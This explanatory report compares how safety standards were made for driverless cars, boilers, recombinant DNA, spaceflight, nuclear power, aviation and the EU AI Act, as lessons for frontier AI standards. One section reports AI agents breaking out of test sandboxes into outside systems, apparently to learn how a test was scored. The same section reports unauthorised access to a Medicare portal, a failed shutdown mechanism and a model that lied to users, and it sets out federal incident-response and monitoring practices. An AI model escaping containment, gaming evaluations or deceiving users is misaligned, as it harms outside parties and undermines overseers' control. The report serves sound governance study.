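The California rules require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can deploy an ordinary driverless car commercially. These miles are too few to show whether the car's death rate is acceptable. Even if nobody died in those 100,000 miles, the calculation used above for IEC 61508 would give 95 percent confidence only that the car kills less than one person per 33,000 miles. American traffic as a whole has roughly one death per 80 million miles. The permit decision therefore depends heavily on the safety case, and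 the DMV must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define.

The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would require a safety case nationwide and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected to an earlier draft because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. In written testimony, Brooks (2026) warned that companies could start commercial service without even a minimal federal safety evaluation.

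### Safety cases without a pass mark

Brooks's objection also applies to UL 4600. Under the standard, a careless company could produce a tidy file that sets a weak target, and nobody outside the company would have a chance to notice.

Defenders can answer that a number would have been worse in 2020, because nobody had enough data to justify one, and a test that every company could pass might have become an excuse to stop looking for hazards. With a list of hundreds of prompts, a company at least has to write down why it thinks a danger is under control. In the pedestrian example, doing so revealed that 200 missed people a day needed an explanation, which someone reading only a test score would not have known.

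Both sides have a point, because the value of a safety case depends on who reads it. An engineer looking for mistakes can use UL 4600 to find them even without a pass mark, but a company that wants permission to launch has less reason to look. The standard becomes more useful to the public when an outsider can read the safety case and refuse a permit because of a gap in it, as the DMV now can.

Even a reader with that power would struggle with an argument that defines safety too narrowly. Koopman and Widen (2024) proposed new definitions because existing standards did not fit some of the problems robotaxis were causing in San Francisco. A robotaxi that stops when its software cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering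 with emergency crews.

NHTSA too now plans objective pass-or-fail tests of driving behaviour. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements", according to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. The article mentions Waymo cars that repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, a fault that a simple test could catch. NHTSA is also funding a three-year, $5 million industry consortium to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*.

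This sequence supports part of the sceptics' claim. More than six years after UL 4600 appeared, the committees have not supplied an agreed measure of how well a driverless car must drive, and the United States still has none. But they have produced a usable way to organise the argument that a car is safe. A frontier AI committee could attempt the same before its members agree on thresholds, provided that someone other than the developer reads the result. NHTSA's planned tests will not make the safety case redundant, since nobody would have written a test for the Cruise collision if even the company's engineers considered it absurd.

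## Standards that followed disasters, and risks with no accident record

The committees that wrote the self-driving standards had few crashes to study. American boiler engineers had thousands of explosions to learn from, yet they did not publish a national code until 1915. Explosions alone did not persuade manufacturers, users and lawmakers to accept common rules.

### A century of exploding boilers

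A steam boiler is a closed vessel of hot water under pressure. If its wall splits, much of the water turns to steam at once and can throw the boiler through a building. James Watt's engines used steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon sold high-pressure engines, which were more powerful and cheaper to run. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, tells this history in a paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

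The new engines first became common on steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers fitted valves to release excess steam and lead plugs that would melt if the boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Nobody understood how pressure built up inside a boiler, and operators could get more work out of an engine by overriding the safety devices. Senator Thomas Hart Benton helped to defeat one safety bill. He said that nearly all steamboat owners were men of the highest integrity and that he had never had an accident himself.

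The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used the US government's first research grant for technology to study boiler explosions for six years. It disproved several popular theories and drew up guidelines for safer designs. In 1852 Congress passed a steamboat law that created the first federal agency to regulate private companies. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study, finds that this law sharply reduced explosions at first, unlike an 1838 law. But boilers had been getting safer per person-mile from the beginning, and the study suggests that federal research may have helped more than federal regulation.

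The 1852 law did not cover factories or locomotives. In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection, noting that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on water. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) began that year. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 in the society's first decade. About 100,000 boilers were in service by 1890, so at least one in 500 exploded in an average year.

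### From the Grover factory to a national code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the building collapsed and burned. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), the Hartford company's account, says the explosion shocked the entire country. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, counted 175 casualties, including 58 deaths. An engineering study estimated that only a quarter as many people would have died if the factory had not kept barrels of solvent behind the boiler house.

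The factory used the old boiler as a backup. An inspector had found it in apparently good condition in December. After the explosion, inspectors discovered a crack in a riveted seam where two plates overlapped. A judge cleared the company, ruling that nobody could have detected the defect. More inspections or lawsuits would not have solved the problem, but a rule about how manufacturers join the plates might have. Thousands of similar boilers were still in use.

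Massachusetts passed a boiler law only in 1907, after an explosion at another shoe factory and a demand from a new governor. Manufacturers had complained of "needless government interference". According to ASME's *Engineering History*, the state set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Explosions continued, and in December 1910 a second-hand boiler with a faulty pressure gauge exploded at an ice company in Pittsfield, killing 17 people. A state inspector had approved the boiler months earlier.

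Once one state had its own rules, a manufacturer who opposed a national code could no longer count on having no rules, and might face different ones in every state. In 1911 Edward Meier, ASME's president, proposed a common code. According to ASME, Meier ran a boiler company and was active in the manufacturers' association. The committee's chairman had sat on the Massachusetts board, and its volunteers came from manufacturers, users, government agencies and other interested groups.

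Some engineers and company officials called the code too complicated. Several manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and railway managers wanted separate inspection rules for their locomotives. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer involved in making boilers, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company and of spreading propaganda for state control of boiler design.

The first edition of the boiler code, dated 1914, appeared in 1915. States and Canadian provinces gradually wrote it into law until only South Carolina was left. Over 30 years, its legislators introduced 20 boiler bills, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Companies that used the equipment opposed them, and a single senator could hold up a bill. Supporters had no accident statistics to show, because without a law nobody had to report accidents. The bill that finally passed in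 2005 left out pressure vessels, which hold gas or liquid under pressure without heating it, because their users had resisted most. While the bill was pending, an explosion killed a boiler operator, and his family helped get it passed.

### How much the code helped

Boiler explosions killed 383 people in the United States in 1905, according to Leveson's IEEE PSES paper. ACHR News reports that accidents with boilers and pressure vessels killed 127 people from 1992 to 2001, or just under 13 a year. Annual deaths fell by about 97 percent, even though the later figure covers more kinds of equipment.

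The code was not the only cause of the improvement. Insurance inspectors found more than 22,000 dangerous defects in 1915 alone. Fitch, writing at about that time, expected further improvement from laws that made employers compensate injured workers. He also noted that locomotive explosions had declined after a federal commission began to approve boiler designs and inspections.

Britain had only 14 deaths from boiler explosions in 1905, which Leveson attributes to strict standards enforced there in the late nineteenth century. Fitch thought America's rapid industrial growth and national habit of "hustle" explained part of the difference between the two countries. Comparing states that adopted the ASME code early with states that waited would be a better test, but South Carolina, which waited longest, kept no count.

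### What accidents teach a committee

ASME's committee could examine decades of ruptured boilers to learn how they failed. It also knew roughly how often they failed, which helps a committee judge whether a precaution is worth its cost. Disasters such as the one at Brockton gave politicians a reason to overrule objectors. People could also judge whether a rule worked by counting later explosions. At 200 explosions a year, chance alone would seldom move the annual count by more than about 30, so a rule that halved the risk would soon have a visible effect.

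A single accident can change the rules. When the *Titanic* sank in April 1912, about 1,500 people died. The ship had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board. This was more than British law required, because the rules depended on tonnage and officials had not updated them for such large ships. In January 1914, 13 countries agreed on the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), a treaty between governments rather than a committee's voluntary standard. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board. The First World War prevented it from taking effect as planned, although some countries adopted parts of it.

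A rule that responds to one accident can also make another more likely. In July 1915 the *Eastland*, an excursion ship that had recently taken on more lifeboats, rolled over at its dock in Chicago, killing 844 people. The ship was already unstable, and the extra weight probably made it less stable.

### Waiting for the first catastrophe

A standards committee on catastrophic AI risk has no comparable accident record, and many people could die if it waits for one. Leveson had a similar worry about software in dangerous systems. Engineers traditionally study failures and write the corrections into engineering codes, but she called this a very slow way to learn and warned that even a few accidents might be disastrous.

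The committee would learn little about the risk from years without a catastrophe. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, there is a 90 percent chance that none happens in ten years. If the chance is 0.1 percent a year, there is a 99 percent chance that none happens. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely help distinguish these two risks. The first catastrophe would provide much better evidence, but it could kill more people than a century of boiler explosions.

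This is a good argument for acting before a disaster, but the committee would still have to work out what to require. The early safety valves and lead plugs failed partly because engineers designed them before understanding explosions. An AI committee that acts early could make the same mistake, so it needs a way to find out what works without relying on past accidents.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

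In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape a laboratory and spread cancer, although no such accident had happened. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss how to resume the work safely.

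The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and a large majority of participants approved it the next morning. It classified experiments by estimated risk and recommended stronger containment for the riskier ones, including the use of weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. It advised against some experiments. Although the scientists had reached a consensus, the statement was not a consensus standard under ISO's definition. The organisers chose whom to invite, and there was no formal balance of interests or right of appeal. They also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

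The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in June 1976, after work by an advisory committee and a public hearing. NIH made compliance a condition of its research grants, but compliance was voluntary for private companies.

Scientists could test their fears by experiment, without waiting for an epidemic. In one study, researchers gave mice bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse tumour virus, and reported in 1979 that the live bacteria had not infected them. Results like this helped NIH relax the guidelines in stages. No known epidemic has resulted from the research, but if the original danger was small, the guidelines did little to prevent one.

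Asilomar is evidence that experts can agree on precautions before anyone has been hurt. The scientists there had strong reasons to agree, because they wanted to resume their work and feared that legislators would impose something worse. A pause of several months was also a much smaller burden on them than it would be on an AI company with billions of dollars invested in computers. Much of American biology depended on one funder that could enforce the agreement, whereas frontier AI developers have many investors and customers.

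### Protecting planets from microbes

Space scientists also wrote rules without an accident to learn from. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific organisation, wanted to stop spacecraft from carrying microbes to other planets or bringing harmful ones back. In 1964 it recommended that a spacecraft landing on another planet have less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of carrying a living organism. Delegates from national academies and international scientific unions govern COSPAR, so companies and consumer groups have a much smaller role there than they can have at ISO.

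The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination but does not specify methods. Space agencies use COSPAR's policy for the details, although it is not binding. NASA took the policy seriously enough to bake its two Viking landers for more than a day before sending them to Mars in 1975.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR) set a strict numerical limit on the probability of contaminating Mars before anyone knew whether microbes could grow there, which counts against the claim that committees cannot write standards while the science is unsettled. But space agencies had to guess many of the probabilities in their calculations, and in 1984 COSPAR largely replaced the calculations with requirements for different types of mission. Nobody knows how much contamination the rules have prevented.

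Compliance was also weaker when it was inconvenient. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for three weeks in case they had brought back lunar microbes, but it had already opened their capsule in the Pacific. In 2019 a private Israeli lander crashed on the Moon carrying thousands of tardigrades, which are tiny, very hardy animals. The organisation that supplied them had not declared them.

### AI agents that broke out of tests

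AI standards committees may now have a record of incidents that fall short of disaster. In 2026 several developers reported that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) had acted outside the limits of a test. In July, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them off the internet. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* reports second-hand that the agents were looking for answers to problems they could not solve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

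On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access in June to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme (Fladgate, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia, according to a security company's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He counts about 30 disclosures by four developers between July and October, about half of which involved outsiders' systems.

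Measured against mass casualties, these were near-misses. On 16 October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling such events. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed them with two security agencies, CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) and the NSA (National Security Agency). The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. By that definition, the break-ins were incidents. The agencies reserve "near-miss" for events that only posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The National Law Review describes the practices, which cover five stages:

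| Stage | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need; expect them to find weaknesses; assess the risk before starting |
| Detect | Monitor agents in several ways; keep them from interfering with the monitors |
| Respond | Stop the affected agents and pause similar ones; preserve the evidence |
| Recover | Check that the improved controls work before restarting |
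| Report | Tell affected outsiders; meet legal reporting duties; share lessons with government and, where appropriate, the public |

ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies wrote the document and that members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback. No committee of balanced interests voted on it, which helped the agencies publish only five months after a NIST workshop on AI incidents. They could also build on existing cybersecurity guidance. The document was a response both to the incidents and to a July 2025 White House request for work on AI incident response.

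Some of the practices are specific enough for an outsider to check, such as keeping agents away from their own monitoring logs. Others leave the hardest decision to the developer. A company should start or resume a test only if its senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI). The leaders of a careless company might accept a high level of risk.

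### Where near-misses can stand in for disasters

A committee can already learn from near-misses how attempts to contain an agent fail. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automatic shutdown mechanism failed, and a model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A committee can conclude from this, without waiting for a death, that developers should test such mechanisms before relying on them. The new practices call for these tests before developers restart agents after an incident.

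It is harder to work out how often these failures happen. Lebanon24 mentions a laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. Fladgate, citing Axios, says that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of events in which agents acted outside acceptable bounds. The two figures probably rest on very different definitions, and developers that search harder will find more incidents. A shared definition would help if developers used it and reported what they found, but South Carolina's missing boiler statistics suggest that relying on developers to do this voluntarily is risky.

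Small numbers of incidents also make it hard to tell whether a new precaution works. Suppose the laboratory with six incidents changed its controls, ran the same number of similar evaluations and had only three. Even if the true rate had not changed, the laboratory would see three or fewer about 15 percent of the time. Several developers would have to pool comparable data before a committee could be confident of an improvement.

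The incidents have created some political pressure. California's governor ordered a review of AI oversight, and a US Senate bill would require large military suppliers of AI to report security incidents within 72 hours. But President Trump called safety warnings a "hoax", and the federal practices remain voluntary. It may be too early to judge the incidents' effect, since Massachusetts did not act until two years after the Brockton disaster, following another explosion.

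Near-misses are less reliable evidence about a model that deceives its developer. The record includes only incidents that someone noticed, so a model that hid its actions better could appear safer. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after it proved adept at lying to users in tests, according to Fladgate. Small failures may also have different causes from large ones. A developer could fix every gap that let agents reach the internet and still learn little about how a more capable model might persuade an employee to give it access.

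Incident reports are least useful for deliberate misuse, such as an attempt to build a biological weapon. The agencies' definition excludes actions that an operator or attacker told the agent to take, so their reports would not be designed to capture these cases. A developer might see a suspicious conversation without learning whether the user was a student, a tester or a terrorist, or why a real plot failed. Even if it found out, publishing the details might help another attacker.

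For misuse, a committee would have to rely on experiments rather than accident records, much as biologists used mice to test whether their fears were justified. Researchers could measure whether a model helps novices complete harmless laboratory tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon. They would still have to estimate how far the results apply to a real weapon, and the committee would have to decide how much help is too much, without an accident to resolve disagreements.

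## Nuclear and aviation safety standards set by intergovernmental bodies

Governments can also write safety standards together instead of leaving them to private standards bodies. They do this for nuclear power through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and for civil aviation through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Companies supply some of the experts, but governments make the final decision. Several researchers have proposed a similar organisation for AI.

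### How the IAEA writes a standard

The Statute of the IAEA, the treaty that created the agency, authorises it to set safety standards that protect health, life and property. The agency published its first standard in 1958, a year after its founding. Nikolaki (2025), in *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards*, counts 133 standards, about a fifth of them under revision. They form three tiers:

| Tier | Content | Who approves it |
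|---|---|---|
| Safety Fundamentals | One objective and ten principles, such as preventing accidents and limiting the risk to individuals | Board of Governors |
| Safety Requirements | What regulators and operators must achieve | Board of Governors |
| Safety Guides | Recommended ways to meet the requirements | Director General |

An operator may meet a requirement by a method other than the one in the guide, so the upper tiers work much like goal-based standards.

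An IAEA safety standard begins with a written proposal. Specialist committees review it first, then the Commission on Safety Standards. IAEA staff and outside experts from regulators, industry and elsewhere write the draft. Once the committees have cleared it, every member state has 120 days to comment, and the staff must record how they dealt with each comment. The committees review the text again before the Commission endorses it.

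The IAEA's standards committees work by consensus. According to Tonhauser's *IAEA Technical Standards Setting* (2009), the agency originally picked committee members for technical competence but later let every member state nominate people, hoping that more countries would follow the standards. Most committees had about 35 members, while the one on transport had more than 120. The government or organisation that sends a member pays that member's costs. According to IAEA training slides (2017), a country that stays silent is counted as not objecting, so a consensus may include countries that never studied the text.

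The IAEA's Board of Governors can decide most questions by simple majority. It always includes the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, which have the most expertise but also the most to lose from strict rules.

The IAEA's *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020) gives a minimum time for each stage of developing a standard. For a Safety Guide, these minimums add up to between 28 and 40 months, depending mostly on how long drafting takes. Higher-tier standards also need Board approval, which adds three and a half months. The proposal takes the first seven months, before drafting begins.

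The IAEA can move faster on familiar subjects. *Swift and Effective* (Picot) reports that the agency updated 11 guides on research reactors together in 12 months, although such revisions usually take several years. Guides on new technology have been harder to produce. When the agency proposed one on demonstrating the safety of innovative reactors, officials from countries including the United States, Britain and Canada already saw a pressing need for it (IAEA, 2022). More than three years later, countries could still comment on the draft (IAEA, *Draft standards posted for official comment by Member States*). The agency's guide to software in nuclear control systems was nine years old in 2009 and was not replaced until 2016 (Johnson and Duchac, 2017).

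Some of the delay is deliberate. The IAEA's long-term plan (2025) requires "a certain level of maturity" in an emerging topic before work on a guide begins. If knowledge or experience is insufficient, the agency should consider another kind of publication, such as a report. The agency partly accepts the sceptics' claim that committees cannot codify unsettled practice, but it applies this limit to detailed methods and still sets broad principles and requirements.

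### When IAEA standards bind

IAEA standards bind the agency and any project it assists. Countries can otherwise adopt, adapt or ignore them. Britain, for example, used them as a benchmark when it reviewed its own nuclear safety principles, according to ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*.

The rules on transporting radioactive material have more force because other agreements incorporate them. Tonhauser lists ICAO's rules for air cargo, the equivalent rules for shipping, and European agreements on road and rail. A country that wants to send such material abroad therefore has a practical reason to comply.

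Tonhauser also argues that voluntary documents sometimes attract more support than treaties. Between 2003 and 2009, 94 countries made a political commitment to a code on radioactive sources, while only ten joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. But the convention had been open since 1994 and many countries with reactors had already joined, so comparing only those years overstates the code's relative support. It is also easier for a country to promise to follow a code than to follow it.

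### ICAO and the right to differ

ICAO has a stronger legal basis. In Article 37 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries agreed to make their aviation rules as uniform as practicable and gave ICAO the job of adopting international standards. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, and a new one typically takes about two years.

Proposals for aviation standards come from several sources, including accident investigations, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A panel of government and industry experts works out the details. The Air Navigation Commission, which has 19 technically qualified members, reviews the text and sends it to governments and industry for comment. ICAO's 36-country Council then votes.

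Article 90 requires two-thirds of the Council, or 24 votes, to adopt a standard. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of all 193 member states register disapproval, so here too states that don't respond count as consenting. Article 38 lets a country keep its own practice if it finds compliance impracticable and notifies ICAO of the difference.

The right to opt out changes which texts members may accept. In the earlier example of seven members, a two-thirds rule requires five votes, and the strictest text that five members accept is at level 5. If members could opt out of a text after voting for it, those with low limits would have less reason to resist a stricter one. The committee might then adopt a text at level 8, but only two members would follow it. Opting out can therefore produce a strict standard that applies to few of the countries that most need it.

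Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliges countries to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country that opts out and sets weaker rules may therefore find that its airlines cannot fly abroad.

### Audits of national regulators

Since 1999 ICAO has also audited how well countries supervise aviation. Its auditors use standard questions to check, for example, whether a country has an aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make airlines fix known problems. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily.

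After more than 25 years of ICAO safety audits, the average country still lacks nearly a third of what ICAO looks for. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67 percent for audit activities from 2022 to 2024. Countries scored lowest on accident investigation (56.05 percent) and on resolving safety issues they had already found (57.14 percent). Aviación al Día gives a global average of 69.8 percent for 2025.

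Audits are also infrequent. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) records 20 audit activities and seven postponements in 2025. At that rate, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once. The new official in charge of the audits sees a need to explore time limits on old results.

A bad audit result can still have serious consequences. In 2015 ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern about Thailand. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which stopped Thai airlines from opening American routes. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025. Nigeria's audit score rose from 70.12 percent in 2023 to 91.45 percent in April 2026 after it corrected many of the faults auditors had found, according to LogistAfrica's *Nigeria*.

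These scores measure a regulator's capacity, not the safety of a particular aircraft. Years before the Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX, ICAO had rated American oversight far above the world average.

### Committees of governments and committees of firms

| | ISO | IAEA | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | National standards bodies | Government nominees, then the Board or Director General | 36 governments on the Council |
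| Voting rule | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, no more than a quarter of all votes against | Consensus in committees; usually a simple majority on the Board | Two-thirds |
| Who pays for experts | Mostly their employers | The government or organisation that sends them | The government or organisation that sends them |
| Time for a new standard | 18 to 36 months | At least 28 months | About two years |
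| Force | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it | Binding only on the agency and the projects it assists, unless countries adopt it | Countries comply or notify a difference |

Neither intergovernmental body is clearly faster than ISO. Their advantage is that the people who set the standards answer to governments, which can make those standards law. A regulator's employee is also freer to support a rule that would cost a manufacturer money.

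Governments have economic interests too, and a country with many old reactors may resist a rule that would require it to rebuild them. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require new and existing plants to be designed to avoid long-term contamination beyond the site. The United States was among the opponents and argued that countries would take years to ratify an amendment. In February 2015 the members instead agreed by consensus on a declaration, which has no legal force and asks for "reasonably practicable" improvements at existing plants. Although this was a treaty negotiation, it followed the pattern that sceptics expect of a standards committee.

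### What changed after Chernobyl

The IAEA published a design code for nuclear power plants in 1978, but it did not bind the Soviet Union. The agency's safety advisory group concluded in 1992 that the reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 fell short of the Soviet standards in force when engineers designed it. A stricter international code would probably have made little difference to a government that did not enforce its own rules.

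Soviet authorities had not told other countries about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986 before Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had negotiated two treaties through the IAEA, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping them respond. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers the plants themselves, until 1994. It sets general duties and requires countries to review each other's reports, but it has no detailed design rules or penalties.

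An AI body might find it easiest to reach agreements in the same order. A duty to report incidents promptly burdens a developer much less than a limit on what it may build, and OpenAI's 84-day delay in notifying Australia suggests that such a duty would be useful.

### Tsunami estimates before Fukushima

Fukushima is more damaging to the case for consensus standards, because a Japanese committee had produced a method for estimating the hazard that destroyed the plant. The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres. In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunami heights, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, used it to raise the estimate to 5.7 metres. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry later found that most members of the committee that produced the method came from the electricity industry.

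In 2008 TEPCO tried a different assumption, from a government research body, about where a large earthquake could occur. It calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. TEPCO asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question instead of building defences against such a wave. It reported the calculation to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled the cooling of three reactors.

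The IAEA published a guide on coastal flooding, including tsunamis, in 2003, but Japan did not have to follow it. In its 2015 report on the Fukushima Daiichi accident, the agency found that Japanese rules had fallen short of international practice in several areas, including the re-evaluation of natural hazards. An IAEA team had also reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007, but countries can reject the recommendations from such reviews.

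Following the 2003 guide more closely might not have produced an estimate of 15 metres, since experts still disagreed about the earthquake. But a regulator that demanded regular reassessments would have had reason to ask for the 2008 calculation much earlier. The main failure was that nobody outside the company used the international guide to force a decision before the disaster.

The IAEA published a newer guide on flooding and other natural hazards later in 2011. GRS's *Safety Standards in development* lists a revision that countries could comment on until November 2025.

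### Proposals for an AI body

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible institutions. The one most like ICAO and the IAEA is an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set international standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The other three would respectively build scientific consensus, widen access to AI and conduct safety research.

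In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues extended the ICAO comparison by proposing an international organisation that would certify countries and leave each one to regulate its own developers. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could stop exporting AI chips to it. This resembles the pressure other countries put on Thailand. Inspectors could examine a national regulator without seeing every company's models, but, as in aviation, a capable regulator could still approve a dangerous product.

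*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with stronger powers than those of ICAO or the IAEA, neither of which can order an airline to stop flying or a reactor to shut down. The treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's protection against theft and how the company makes decisions. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

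Proposals for such treaties differ widely on where supervision should begin. Scholefield and colleagues found suggested thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a factor of 10,000. Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and a few add a third threshold above which all development would be banned.

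### Whether the models fit frontier AI

Governments built many of the first reactors and trained people who later worked for nuclear regulators, whereas most frontier AI experts work for a few companies. An AI body could recruit industry experts for its panels, as ICAO does, and promise to protect trade secrets, as the IAEA's Statute requires its staff to do. But each government would still need someone to judge those experts' proposals. Even in aviation, countries' average score for qualified technical staff in ICAO's audits was only 63.21 percent. Scholefield and colleagues named only six countries, besides the EU, that had set up an AI safety institute or something similar by early 2025.

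Rivalry between countries is a harder problem. Rivals can cooperate on safety, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when both joined the IAEA during the Cold War, but safer power stations did not usually put either country at a military disadvantage. Ho and colleagues warn that the geopolitical benefits of advanced AI may discourage governments from regulating it adequately. Exclusion from foreign markets worked against Thailand because its airlines needed those markets more than other countries needed Thai flights. The same threat would be much weaker against the United States or China, where many of the leading AI developers are based. Trager and colleagues' plan therefore depends on both countries wanting it for their own protection.

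The IAEA and ICAO also began with hazards that specialists understood fairly well. Doctors had studied radiation injuries for decades before the IAEA's first standard, and aircraft had been flying for 40 years when countries signed the Chicago Convention. Scholefield and colleagues call testing for dangerous AI capabilities an immature science, and quote the British AI institute's view that such tests cannot yet be used to certify a system as safe. An AI body that applied the IAEA's rule on maturity might have to limit itself to principles, reporting duties and provisional guidance for some time.

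Provisional guidance would also have to change quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, the cost would fall to about a fifteenth of its starting level in the 28 months that even a quick IAEA guide takes, so many more developers could afford the same capability. Some proposals would therefore keep the treaty's general duties stable and let a smaller body revise the threshold. One calls for a meeting every year, while some researchers think a review may be necessary every couple of months, which is less time than the IAEA takes to approve a proposal for a guide.

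## The EU AI Act: committee standards and an expert-drafted code

The EU AI Act sets general duties and leaves much of the detail to other documents. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the detail was to come from consensus standards. For the most capable general-purpose models, it came from a Code of Practice that independent experts wrote after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Work on the two began within about 16 months of each other and supports the same law, so they are easier to compare than the cases of aircraft software and window blinds.

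### Standards for high-risk systems

Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and allow for human oversight, among other requirements. In May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards that would turn these requirements into technical specifications. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives companies a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

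In September 2024 the two bodies reported significant delays. The Commission then replaced its request with one that matched the final law. The new request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covered ten subjects and gave JTC 21 until 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. It published the first of the standards eleven months after that deadline.

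The table's dates come from several sources. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, lists the committee's main projects in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) is one of the drafts, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives the timetable for another ("pr" marks a draft). The date of the Official Journal listing comes from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

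| Subject | Main document | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July; listed in the Official Journal on 14 October |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | At the enquiry stage from May |
| Record keeping | prEN 18229-1 | At the enquiry stage from 28 May; publication expected in May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Still a draft in July |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Still a draft in July |
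| Data quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | Still drafts in July |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision | Still a draft in July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Still a draft in July |
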